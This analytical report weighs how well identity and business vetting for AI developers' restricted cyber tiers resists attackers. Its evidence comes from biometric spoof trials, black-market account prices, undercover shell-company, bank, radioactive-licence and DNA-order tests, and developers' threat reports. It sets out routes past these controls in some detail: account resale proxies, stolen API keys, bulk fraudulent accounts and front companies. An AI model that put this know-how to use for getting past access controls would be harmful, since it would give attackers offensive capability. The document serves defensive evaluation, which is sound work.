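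Those comparisons mostly paired people who look nothing alike. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that when DHS paired people of similar demographics, the median system made about 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptable. Shufti, another vendor that did well, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. A criminal with many stolen documents could look for one whose owner resembles him in more than demographics, so his chances are probably better than one in 5,000, though they are still poor against a good system. Three vendors' systems also rejected honest people more than half the time.

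Results for liveness were more mixed. DHS tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn his head, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the image. Only three of the active systems and one of the passive ones met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Two of the 18 met every minimum standard:

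| System | Attacks accepted | Real users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Another active system stopped every attack but rejected 6% of real users, one percentage point above the limit. In the earlier trial, which had 660 participants and more than 1,200 attacks, the worst system failed on 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, while the median system failed on 2%. Active systems in that trial made errors with 20% of users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

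If errors are independent, these rates imply that roughly 4% to 8% of honest applicants would fail at the first attempt with Microblink's document check and either of the two liveness systems in the table. The 10% failure rate used in the worked example is slightly high for the best software and far too low for much of what DHS tested.

The trials are hard to apply to a particular AI developer. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would verify some new accounts with software from Persona, according to Okta, which sells sign-in software. Press coverage of the trial has not named Persona among the vendors, and the results are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether it took part.

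### Certificates and deepfakes

Vendors often advertise that a laboratory has tested their liveness software to ISO/IEC 30107-3. This standard covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a photo or a mask. It sets out how to run the tests and report two error rates, the share of attacks accepted for each type of fake and the share of real users rejected. It does not set a pass mark, so how hard it is to earn a certificate depends on the laboratory's criteria and choice of fakes.

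The standard does not cover injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds the software a false video signal in place of the camera's. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers how to test defences against them. A product can be certified against one kind of attack and have no defence against the other. Neither document covers forged passports or real people who take a selfie on someone else's behalf.

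DHS's liveness trial also tested only presentation attacks, so it provides no acceptance rate for deepfakes delivered by injection. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined injected deepfakes but did not measure a rate either. It reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera feed, collected from forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and three of those could feed their output into a live check. These findings come from the tools' websites and documentation, not direct testing. Most of the camera tools seemed unable to reliably defeat modern checks, particularly checks that gave unpredictable prompts.

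The report's summary nevertheless warns that some tools can already undermine digital identity checks. This may be right, but toolmakers' claims are weak evidence for it. The report also repeats figures from companies that sell defences, including iProov's figure of a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024. A percentage increase doesn't show how many attacks there were or how many succeeded. TechRadar's *AI-generated threats are hitting businesses harder than ever* reports that the security firm Flashpoint counted more than 63,000 online posts about using AI to beat identity checks. That count covers what criminals discuss and offer for sale, so it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded either.

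### What phone numbers and identities cost

Black-market prices are another way to judge a check. If a check is hard to pass, people who can get others through it should be able to charge a lot.

The most systematic data cover the weakest check, a code sent to a mobile phone. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index uses listings from a few large vendors to track the daily price of getting such a code through someone else's number on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Requiring ID for phone numbers can therefore raise the price of fake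 accounts on every platform that uses phone numbers to verify users.

The researchers also used the service to try to verify fake US Facebook accounts. One large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At $0.26 a try with no refunds, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the worse provider and $0.29 from the better one. Either amount is trivial for someone who wants a single account, but verifying a million would cost about $1.24 million or $290,000, respectively.

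COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms in the index but gives no price for it. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, users no longer need a phone number to open an account, but they do need one to create their first API key, the credential that lets software use OpenAI's models. One number can verify up to three accounts. Phone verification may slow down people who open accounts in bulk, but it has little effect on who gets into a vetted tier.

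Evidence on full identity checks is much patchier. AMLTRIX, an open-source anti-money-laundering project, surveyed 25 dark-web markets and forums. It found packages containing a scan of an identity document, a matching selfie and personal data from about $30, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *The dark web’s discount identity market for bank biometrics*. This is the price of an attempt, and the survey does not show how often attempts succeed. It also does not cover hiring a real person to appear on camera.

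Resistant AI's *I need a verified US account, how can I buy?* describes "account farms" that advertise active accounts that have already passed every identity check. In 2023, advertised prices for verified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges ran from $20 at Paxful to $1,170 at Kraken, according to Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web*. More recently, MEXC, itself an exchange, reposted figures that put stolen cryptocurrency accounts at $60 to $400, with an average of $105. Buyers of stolen accounts are paying partly for the chance to steal money, so the prices of those accounts are a poor guide to what AI accounts would sell for.

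All of these are asking prices, and nobody knows how many sales take place. CertiK's *KYC'd wallet sales on dark net markets* found adverts for verified cryptocurrency accounts on only 4% of 300 dark-web markets. CertiK concluded that this part of the trade was small, though it expected more on Telegram and Discord. Many offers are also scams. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026) reports that verified bank accounts are for sale, but also that criminals attacking other criminals are changing these markets. LexisNexis and Resistant AI sell fraud detection and gain from alarming findings, which is a reason to give CertiK's less alarming result some weight.

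### How account resale works

An account reseller can hand over a login, but larger operations sell a service that relays customers' requests to AI accounts. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains the mechanism, which many legitimate businesses also use. The customer sends a request to the operator's server with a credential that the operator issued. The server picks an AI account from its pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request to the developer and returns the answer. If the developer closes an account, the operator can switch to another, and the customer may not notice.

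The buyer of a verified account never faces the identity check because the developer performed it on someone else. Afterwards, the developer recognises the account by its credential. Better document or liveness software does not help if the registered holder is a real person with a real passport, because the check identified him correctly. The developer could ask for new selfies periodically, but a holder who rents out his account can take those too.

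Okta looked at this trade in mid-2026 and found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. One service charged 5% to 15% of the official price for each unit of text, which it said was possible because it pooled accounts with free sign-up credits. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. Chinese-language services appeared to be larger and far more numerous than the English-language ones aimed at criminals, mainly because American developers do not sell to users in China.

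Most customers of resale services are probably not planning attacks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, many by authors in places where the official services are unavailable. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17. A developer that sees an account with many users therefore cannot infer that any of them is malicious, and an attacker who buys access this way is one among many ordinary customers.

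Resold access to AI models is often poor. Zhang and colleagues tested whether 24 endpoints from three services provided the model they advertised, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% and the resold versions about 37%. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was finished. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For identical requests, five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official service, and at least one charged for the excess. Wu and colleagues do not accuse any operator of deliberate fraud.

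A buyer also gives up some secrecy. The developer does not have the buyer's name, but the operator can read every prompt and answer that passes through its server, and Okta notes that operators may sell this material. A crew planning an extortion would be trusting its plans to a stranger who already breaks contracts with AI developers.

Developers can make resale harder by requiring a passkey, a sign-in credential bound to a device, and by replacing permanent API keys with ones that expire. Okta recommends both, and had not seen passkeys in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. Okta sells these products, and it concedes that a passkey will not stop a determined person from opening an account by hand. The hardware key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak Blue should therefore help most against accounts created in bulk.

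None of these prices is for an account in a vetted tier. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* shows forum adverts for AI accounts that have passed verification, but it gives no price and does not establish that any of the accounts had cyber approval. The publisher, Hudson Rock, sells monitoring for stolen credentials.

### What the prices mean for each class

With these figures, the rule implies that an application is worthwhile for some people but not for others, even though the market offers all of them the same goods.

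For a casual misuser who values access at $100, a $30 identity package is worth buying only if it works at least 30% of the time, even if his time is free. None of the acceptance rates reported above for individual document systems is that high. A ready-made account might suit him better, but if half the sellers are frauds, he should pay no more than $50. Okta found a seller who asked $40 for a "created" account with an AI video service, and the offer was a trick. Price alone might not stop him, but most curious students will not bother to find a seller and pay in cryptocurrency with a fair chance of losing the money.

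Whether identity verification deters a low-resource criminal depends heavily on which software the developer bought. If the $30 package succeeds as often as the fakes in the DHS trial, he would spend about $220 on average to get past the system that accepted 13.8% of them, and about $3,400 to get past Microblink's. If access is worth $2,000 to him, he would try the first system but not Microblink's. The comparison is crude, since scans in a package may do better or worse than the trial's fakes, but a better document check can plausibly deter people in this class.

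Even a cost of $3,400 is small for an organised crime group that values access at $100,000. The earlier example assumed $1,000 per attempt, which was near the top of the advertised range for verified accounts, and lower prices would make the group more willing to try. The developer can raise the group's costs more by closing accounts quickly than by improving the selfie check. A $1,000 account costs less than $3 a day if it lasts a year, but about $143 a day, plus the disruption, if it lasts a week. An individual's account would also give the group access only to the lower tiers.

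Black-market prices are negligible for a state program. The most expensive camera tool in the World Economic Forum's sample costs about $3,000. A state program may never need the market, since its own employees can pass the check honestly, but it might still rent an account to hide its involvement. Anton Dek, who helped create the Cambridge index, says state actors are hard to observe in the market for fake accounts because they often rely on their own infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some of the work.

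## Undercover tests of checks on organisations

Only organisations can join the tiers in which models do most openly offensive work, so a convincing fake company would help a serious attacker more than a convincing fake passport. Nobody appears to have published an undercover test of whether a fake company could get into one of these tiers. An outside researcher who tried would have to lie to the developer, and OpenAI's form requires applicants to warrant that their answers are true, but a developer could commission such a test itself.

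Better evidence comes from other sectors. Researchers and government investigators have posed as customers of banks, DNA manufacturers, suppliers of radioactive material and firms that sell companies. In each case they used the name of a fake or little-known organisation to ask for something a criminal would also want.

### Buying a company

Business verification starts by confirming that an organisation legally exists. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested how easily someone can create one anonymously. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find the real owner of any company. At the time of the study, this depended in practice on the firms that form companies for customers, because hardly any official registry recorded real owners.

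In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, using the names of 21 invented consultants. (The figure is 7,146 emails in a later paper by members of the same team.) Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers bought nothing, so the experiment measured which documents firms asked for, not how well they would have checked them.

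Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity document. A total of 48%, including these firms, fell short of the standard, which the researchers took to be a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID. Many firms never replied. Even if all of these are counted as refusals, 8.4% of the approaches in the international sample led to an offer with no identity check, so a buyer would have needed about 12 emails, on average, to be offered a company that nobody could trace to him. Such companies can cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

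The researchers randomly assigned customer profiles to see whether firms treated suspicious customers differently. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Those with the corruption profile came from countries such as Uzbekistan and Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. Those with the terrorism-financing profile were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another group matched the low-risk profile but offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

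| Profile (international sample) | Approaches | No reply | Offer without any ID | Demand for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Extra payment for secrecy | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

The corruption profile received anonymous offers as often as the low-risk one. The terrorism profile received fewer, mostly because fewer firms replied. Among the firms that replied, 34% demanded certified ID from the low-risk profile, 33% from the corruption profile and 37% from the terrorism profile. Firms that noticed a risk therefore tended to ignore the customer, and those that still replied did not check him much more strictly.

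Most of the non-responses had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent a harmless question to firms that had never answered, 91% of the international ones ignored that too. But the profiles were assigned at random, so the extra 13 percentage points of non-response to the terrorism profile were probably a form of refusal. Such refusals protect only against customers who look dangerous. Someone setting up a front organisation would choose the low-risk profile, so the top row of the table is the best guide to their chances of success.

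The checks worked much better where somebody enforced them. Firms in tax havens offered to set up an untraceable company in about one in 25 approaches, compared with about one in eight for firms in rich countries, and several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Reminding firms of the FATF standard made little difference, but in the US, mentioning enforcement by the tax authority reduced such offers from 11.1% to 7.6%. Even so, only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for certified ID, and firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to sell untraceable companies. An AI developer that confirms a company is registered in Delaware therefore learns very little about who is behind it.

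*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. Anonymous offers rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so these changes may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules. Britain and the European Union had meanwhile promoted public registers of company owners. Those registers accepted owners' declarations without proof, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ with an address in "Heaven". A developer that looked up an applicant in such a register would have seen only the applicant's own unverified claims.

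### Opening a bank account

Banks are more heavily regulated than firms that sell companies, and some have paid billions of dollars in fines, so they might check customers more carefully. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, tested this with companies they had incorporated themselves. They emailed about 5,000 banks, three times each, to ask for a corporate account and a list of the documents required. The emails did not mention the research, but they contained no false statements. One of the researchers owned the companies and had done the consulting work that the emails described. Such an applicant is closer to a front organisation than an invented consultant is, because everything it says about itself can be true.

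Each company's place of registration indicated its risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists companies registered in Australia and New Zealand for comparison, in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles to represent tax havens, in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh to represent corruption risk, and in Pakistan to represent terrorism-financing risk. Some of the emails also included a firm refusal to reveal the owner's identity. The stated value of the companies' business ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

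Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 approaches, or 22.7%. They refused Pakistani applicants and those that insisted on secrecy more often, but otherwise the risk profile made little difference. They did not ask riskier customers for more proof. The amount of business made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly took risks for profit. The 116 scholars whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version, concludes in its summary that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all.

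Their preferred explanation is that large organisations follow scripts. A bank writes a standard procedure so that thousands of employees treat customers consistently, and the employees then apply it to everyone. The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiment observed emails and not decisions inside banks. Scripted checking is still a plausible risk for a vetted tier. Anthropic's itemised list for Red Team Access could lead reviewers to check only that each item is present, and a patient front organisation can supply every item.

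About a third of the banks' replies that required identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the real owner's, so a passport from the employee or agent who sent the email would apparently have been enough. Professional stand-ins often serve as directors for hundreds of companies whose owners they may not know, so even a perfect check of a stand-in's passport does not show who controls the company.

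AI developers risk leaving the same gap. Anthropic's listed requirements for a small testing firm do not include the owners' identities, so an honest administrator could pass every check while working for an owner he has never met. Asking for the owners' names would not be enough by itself, as the unverified registers show, but if an owner gave a false name, the developer would at least have a specific false statement to detect.

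Like the company experiment, the bank experiment tested only first contact. A bank that seemed lax by email might have asked harder questions before opening an account, so the results probably understate the checks a real customer would face.

### Getting radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has reported three undercover attempts to get radioactive material, or permission to buy it, through invented companies. The targets were the sellers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses users of such material, and the state regulators that do so in its place.

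In the first test, in 2007, the NRC issued a licence to investigators who posed as businessmen from West Virginia. PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007) reports that they had applied with only a post office box, a phone number and a fax machine.

The next test, reported in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), gave regulators more to examine. Investigators set up three companies, leased vacant space for each, and applied for licences in three states. Two of the states handled licensing themselves, and the NRC handled it in the third. Two of the applications failed. Sellers then agreed to supply the company that got a licence with several batches of category 3 material. Together these would have made up a category 2 quantity, which is more dangerous and which GAO considered attractive for a dirty bomb, a device that uses ordinary explosives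 to spread radioactive material.

All three companies had an address but no business, so the outcomes probably differed because some officials looked more closely than others. Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’* reports that GAO had not tried to make the site look like a working company, and that the official in the successful case accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business. Exchange Monitor's *GAO uncovers lax NRC security measures* adds that the company had promised to build its facilities, write safety procedures and hire qualified staff once it had the licence. An inspector who insisted on seeing these before the licence was issued would have found an empty room.

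Three attempts, with one success, are too few to estimate a pass rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The test is more useful for showing how one official willing to accept promises could defeat a process that worked elsewhere.

In the third test, investigators avoided the regulators. From 2020 they set up five shell companies with websites. They then found images of genuine licences online and altered them to name their own companies, according to *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials*, a notice from New Jersey's environment department (NJDEP). GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted the fraudulent licences. The investigators refused the shipments on delivery, so the material went back to the senders, according to the security news site HSToday.

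The forgeries worked because the sellers did not confirm them with the regulators that had supposedly issued them. The investigators had also kept each order below the quantity at which stricter controls applied. GAO's main recommendation was that the NRC should immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences, according to the NRC's reply (NRC, 2023). A seller would need only a phone call or a database search to do this, and even a better forgery would fail this check.

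The investigators also showed that a buyer could collect a more dangerous quantity through several small orders. This is less of a concern for vetted tiers, because the model refuses the same openly offensive requests whether an attacker has one lower-tier account or ten. An attacker can still try to divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

### Ordering dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequence a customer wants and the customer. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank IFP, distinguishes between these two kinds of screening. In October 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested both at once.

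With FBI approval, a team led by the biologist Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the shipments contained enough DNA to make the virus three times over. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research, and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does not perform laboratory experiments. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that the delivery address was an office with no laboratory space. Even so, 12 of the 13 companies in the industry's voluntary biosecurity consortium shipped the fragments. Only one of the 38 companies detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

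A quick look at the buyer's stated employer should have prompted the companies to ask why it wanted viral DNA. They had no legal duty to ask, since, as Esvelt told the senators, no law regulated DNA synthesis. The team had lightly disguised the orders, and a company whose software flagged nothing dangerous in the sequence had little reason to spend time checking the buyer. The result therefore does not show how well the companies would have examined a customer they already suspected. It is much better evidence that companies neglected customer screening for orders that looked routine than that such screening fails when companies try it.

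Vetted tiers have an advantage here because the developer examines every applicant before granting access, regardless of what they plan to ask the model. But a DNA company can ask what a suspicious order is for, while an AI developer approves a wide range of future requests at once.

The test is still a standard example of weak controls. Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* cited it in August 2026, almost three years after the orders were placed. Repeating the test would show whether the companies have improved since then.

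### What caught false applicants

The tests differ too much to give a common success rate, but they can be compared with the evidence Anthropic requests from a small testing firm that has no credit for finding vulnerabilities, accreditation or similar standing of its own.

| Evidence | What happened in the tests | Nearest requirement for a small testing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Many firms sold companies without asking for ID | Registration at least one year old |
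| Visible activity | GAO's companies had websites, and sellers shipped to them | Public information about services |
| Copies of documents | Two sellers accepted altered licences | Redacted contract, test report or client reference |
| Confirmation from outside | One DNA company asked for biosafety approval and did not ship | Certificates for two or more testers |
| Premises and staff | Two of GAO's three companies with vacant space failed | No visit |
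| Real owner | About a third of banks' ID requests did not specify the owner | Nothing in the itemised list |

A site visit is probably the strongest of these checks against a shell company, but it would help AI developers less than it helps nuclear regulators. A company that handles radioactive material needs secure storage, and one that works with viral DNA needs a laboratory, but an honest two-person security testing firm may need only laptops and a rented desk. A visitor could not easily tell such a firm from a front, and requiring proper offices would exclude many good small firms.

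The nearest substitute for a site visit is probably a live conversation with the testers about their past work. Someone using another person's certificate would struggle with technical questions, but a competent attacker would answer them well. Like a site visit, the conversation would establish that the people and skills on the form exist, but not who the people work for.

AI developers could more easily adopt the practice of confirming a document with the body that issued it. Anthropic already prefers this, and the forged licences show why. But a certification directory shows only that a certificate exists, so a fake company could name a real certificate holder who has never heard of the company. The developer can detect this only by also contacting the holder at an address that the applicant did not supply.

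Redacted contracts and test reports are much weaker evidence than the genuine documents the investigators altered, which named their holders and which sellers could have checked with the regulator. A redacted document may hide the client's name, which a reviewer would need to confirm the document. The redaction is reasonable, since clients do not want outsiders to read about their security flaws. Reviewers could instead ask the client to confirm the contract privately, then check that the client is an established organisation with no link to the applicant, since front organisations can vouch for each other.

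None of the tests compared new companies with old ones, so they offer no direct evidence about a minimum company age. GAO's last investigation does suggest that a patient group could meet a one-year requirement. GAO began setting up its companies in 2020 and did not reveal the operation until March 2022, when any company created in 2020 would have been over a year old. The requirement should work better against low-resource criminals, who usually want access soon and may not maintain a false company for twelve months. It also limits repeated attempts, because a group that loses one company has to wait a year for the next unless it prepared several in advance.

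Giving reviewers more discretion does not guarantee better decisions. The banks followed standard procedures and missed obvious warning signs, but the official who granted a licence in GAO's second test used judgement and still got it wrong. Requiring evidence that applicants could not simply write themselves would have helped in both cases.

### How far the results carry over

AI developers have at least one advantage over the sellers in these tests, because very few developers offer the strongest cyber models. A buyer of shell companies could approach thousands of firms and needed only one careless reply, so even a small failure rate made anonymous companies easy to find. An attacker refused by one AI developer has few others to try, and a developer that keeps good records can recognise the same people when they return under a new company name. The failure rate of the average company seller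 is therefore a poor estimate of an attacker's chance of entering a vetted tier.

The developer can also withdraw access within minutes if it notices something wrong after approval, whereas a seller that has shipped a radioactive source or a DNA fragment depends on other people to get it back. The tests ended at or before delivery, so they did not measure how often false customers would have been found out through their later behaviour.

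The success rates measured in these tests are closer to a minimum for state programs than to an estimate of how often they would pass. The testers had small budgets, borrowed little from real businesses and gave up when an application failed. A state program using the same methods would very probably have passed wherever a tester did. An intelligence service could also give its front real staff, real clients and a furnished office, so it could have passed checks that testers failed because a room was empty.

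This reasoning holds for checks of documents, premises and skills, but not for a review that uses government intelligence. A researcher's invented company has no past for an intelligence service to discover, but a real state front may share an address, a director or a source of money with organisations the service already watches. The front could therefore fail a review that the researcher's company would pass. None of the tests measured this kind of review, which in Anthropic's program applies only to Specialized Access.

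Organised crime groups are probably better able to pass these checks than the undercover testers were, but less able than a state. They could lease an office, set up a website and wait a year, and they may already own companies for laundering money. Two certified testers would be harder to find, though a group could hire them under a false pretext. The worked example gave these groups a 50% pass rate. The undercover tests, which obtained one licence in three attempts and 36 shipments from 38 companies, cannot confirm that figure because the checks were so different. They do make a rate near zero hard to believe for any review that accepts documents without confirming them.

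A casual misuser is unlikely to bother creating a company. A low-resource criminal could buy one for a few hundred dollars, less than some verified accounts cost on the black market, but would still lack the other evidence that Red Team Access requires.

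## What AI developers' threat reports show about each class of actor

GAO's investigators and Esvelt's team only posed as dangerous customers, whereas AI developers' threat reports describe real misusers whom the developers caught and banned. Some of these reports explain how the misusers got access to the models. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases range from fake dating apps to missile guidance software. How an actor got access to Claude matters more for judging identity checks than what the actor did with it, because a check can only stop people who have to go through it.

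The codes in the table are Anthropic's names for the groups it tracks.

| Class | Actor | Route to Claude | Whose identity a document and selfie would have confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource criminal | Lone hacktivist (GTG-50029) | Keys stolen from customers | The keys' real owners |
| Low-resource criminal | Fake-news producer in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | 29 accounts in rotation | The producer, or people who lent him their identities |
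| Organised crime group | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Keys stolen from victims | The keys' real owners |
| Well-funded group | Alibaba (GTG-16005) | Thousands of fraudulent accounts | Nobody, or thousands of hired people |
| Well-funded group | French advertising agency (GTG-54002) | One account | An employee of a real company |
| State program | Users of a biology research platform | Relays and resellers | The resellers and their account holders |
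| State program | Consultant to Malian intelligence (GTG-50027) | One ordinary subscription | The consultant |

Anthropic's report describes nobody who applied for a vetted tier. Most of these actors got around regional blocks or ordinary sign-up, which are much weaker barriers than vetting. The table also includes no casual misusers, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. The report therefore doesn't show how many curious students a passport check would deter.

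### Stolen keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist worked alone for a month and didn't have to apply for access, because the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys that customers had accidentally left exposed in public software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had got inside at least 14 of them. In the decision rule, C was close to zero, since the hacktivist only had to find the keys, and q was low because the trail led first to the keys' owners.

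The case is also relevant to the harm weights in the worked example. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state programs and individuals, so the skill shown in an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If this is right, low-resource criminals should get more weight than their budgets suggest. But Anthropic is generalising from cases it selected because they were remarkable, and the typical low-resource criminal may achieve much less.

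Organised criminals also used stolen keys. ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and demanding payment not to leak it. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the group took AI keys from companies they broke into and switched their own work to those keys. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key can be resold, and it lets the thief use AI at the owner's expense. It also hides the thief, because the developer attributes the activity to the key's owner.

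Better identity verification would not have prevented this. If Anthropic had asked the account holder for a passport and a selfie, the victim would have passed and the thief would have kept the key. Replacing keys often is more useful. The seven-day limit for organisations with Defense Access would have cut the thief's three weeks of use to one at most, unless the thief was still inside the victim's systems and could take the new key.

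One of the attackers also claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had paid them genuine rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a platform on which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. If the claim is true, this person has a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which reviewers may look for when an individual applies for Defense Access. HackerOne could confirm the payments, but that would not reveal the extortion.

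A Russian-speaking criminal actor, GTG-50020, broke into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and in one case sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the stolen data. It then stole keys from an AI vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the actor also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Anthropic model, and all of them failed.

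This actor had also built up a stock of verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, partly by automating the verification steps, and had taken over sessions in which victims verified themselves. It would have been a plausible applicant for a vetted tier, but Anthropic mentions no application. Its failures are therefore better evidence about the security of unreleased models than about the vetting of customers. They are also too few to rule out a fair chance of success. If each of 13 independent routes had a 20% chance of working, all 13 would still fail about 5% of the time.

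Anthropic warns that some groups look for restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. This makes sense for a criminal who cannot pass the checks himself, because an approved firm has already passed them and may have weaker security than the developer.

### Accounts registered in bulk

Actors who need a lot of access, or expect to lose accounts, often register many accounts at once. The largest networks of accounts in Anthropic's report were used for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, which offers no service in China, accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing this covertly. The report gives enough detail on four of them to estimate how heavily they used each account. The last column assumes that each company spread its requests evenly across its accounts.

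| Company | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 770,000 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 over 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

An account that makes 860 requests a day stands out, at least from ordinary chat users. But accounts that each make six a day look like any other customer's until the developer finds the links between them.

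Identity verification for every account would make such networks much more expensive. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts. At the earlier estimates of about $220 or $3,400 per successful fake, depending on the software, a pool that size would cost about $1.1 million or $17 million, and Alibaba would have to pay again whenever Anthropic banned the accounts. Alibaba could afford the lower sum but might decide that the higher one was not worth it. An attacker who wants working exploits needs only one account, which would cost about $220 or $3,400.

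An actor that hired real people to pass verification would not need forgeries. A Chinese app studio (GTG-15001) used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and, over two weeks, to talk to at least 25,000 people through them. It also paid gig workers to appear on live video calls and reassure suspicious users. Anthropic does not report that any of these workers took a selfie to verify an account, but the studio could easily arrange it.

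Other companies avoided registration. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Checking applicants can't stop a buyer who never opens an account, though a developer can punish the vendors.

In February, Google (2026) also reported frequent attempts to extract its models' abilities, but by private companies all over the world, whereas Anthropic's named cases all involve Chinese companies. The two developers may attract different imitators or have investigated different networks. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the account data behind its attributions.

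### Real companies and front organisations

Some misusers did not need a false identity. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took whichever political side seemed to suit the customer. One operator's account was behind all of them. Business verification would probably have confirmed that the agency existed, and an employee could have shown a real passport.

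BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, is a harder case for a reviewer. Anthropic links it to a platform that managed about a thousand fake social media accounts and targeted voters in Malaysia. The platform's operators presented it as a defensive product for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, which on an application form would sound much like the work that vetted tiers exist to support.

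A reviewer who looked beyond the description might still have found grounds for refusal. LKM would be rejected under the criteria that Anthropic's page listed in October, because its main business is advertising. Another firm in the report, the Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor S2T, might be rejected if its customers are mainly government security bodies. Anthropic believes that someone at or acting for S2T used Claude to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, probably for Arabic-speaking clients. Outside research had already identified S2T as a surveillance vendor, so a web search for its name could have alerted a reviewer.

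According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another of the seven Chinese AI companies, set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself. The shell company resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and offered none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations as training data. A registry extract would presumably have shown a genuine company, so only information about its owners could have exposed the link to MiniMax. Anthropic's list for small testing firms does not request that information.

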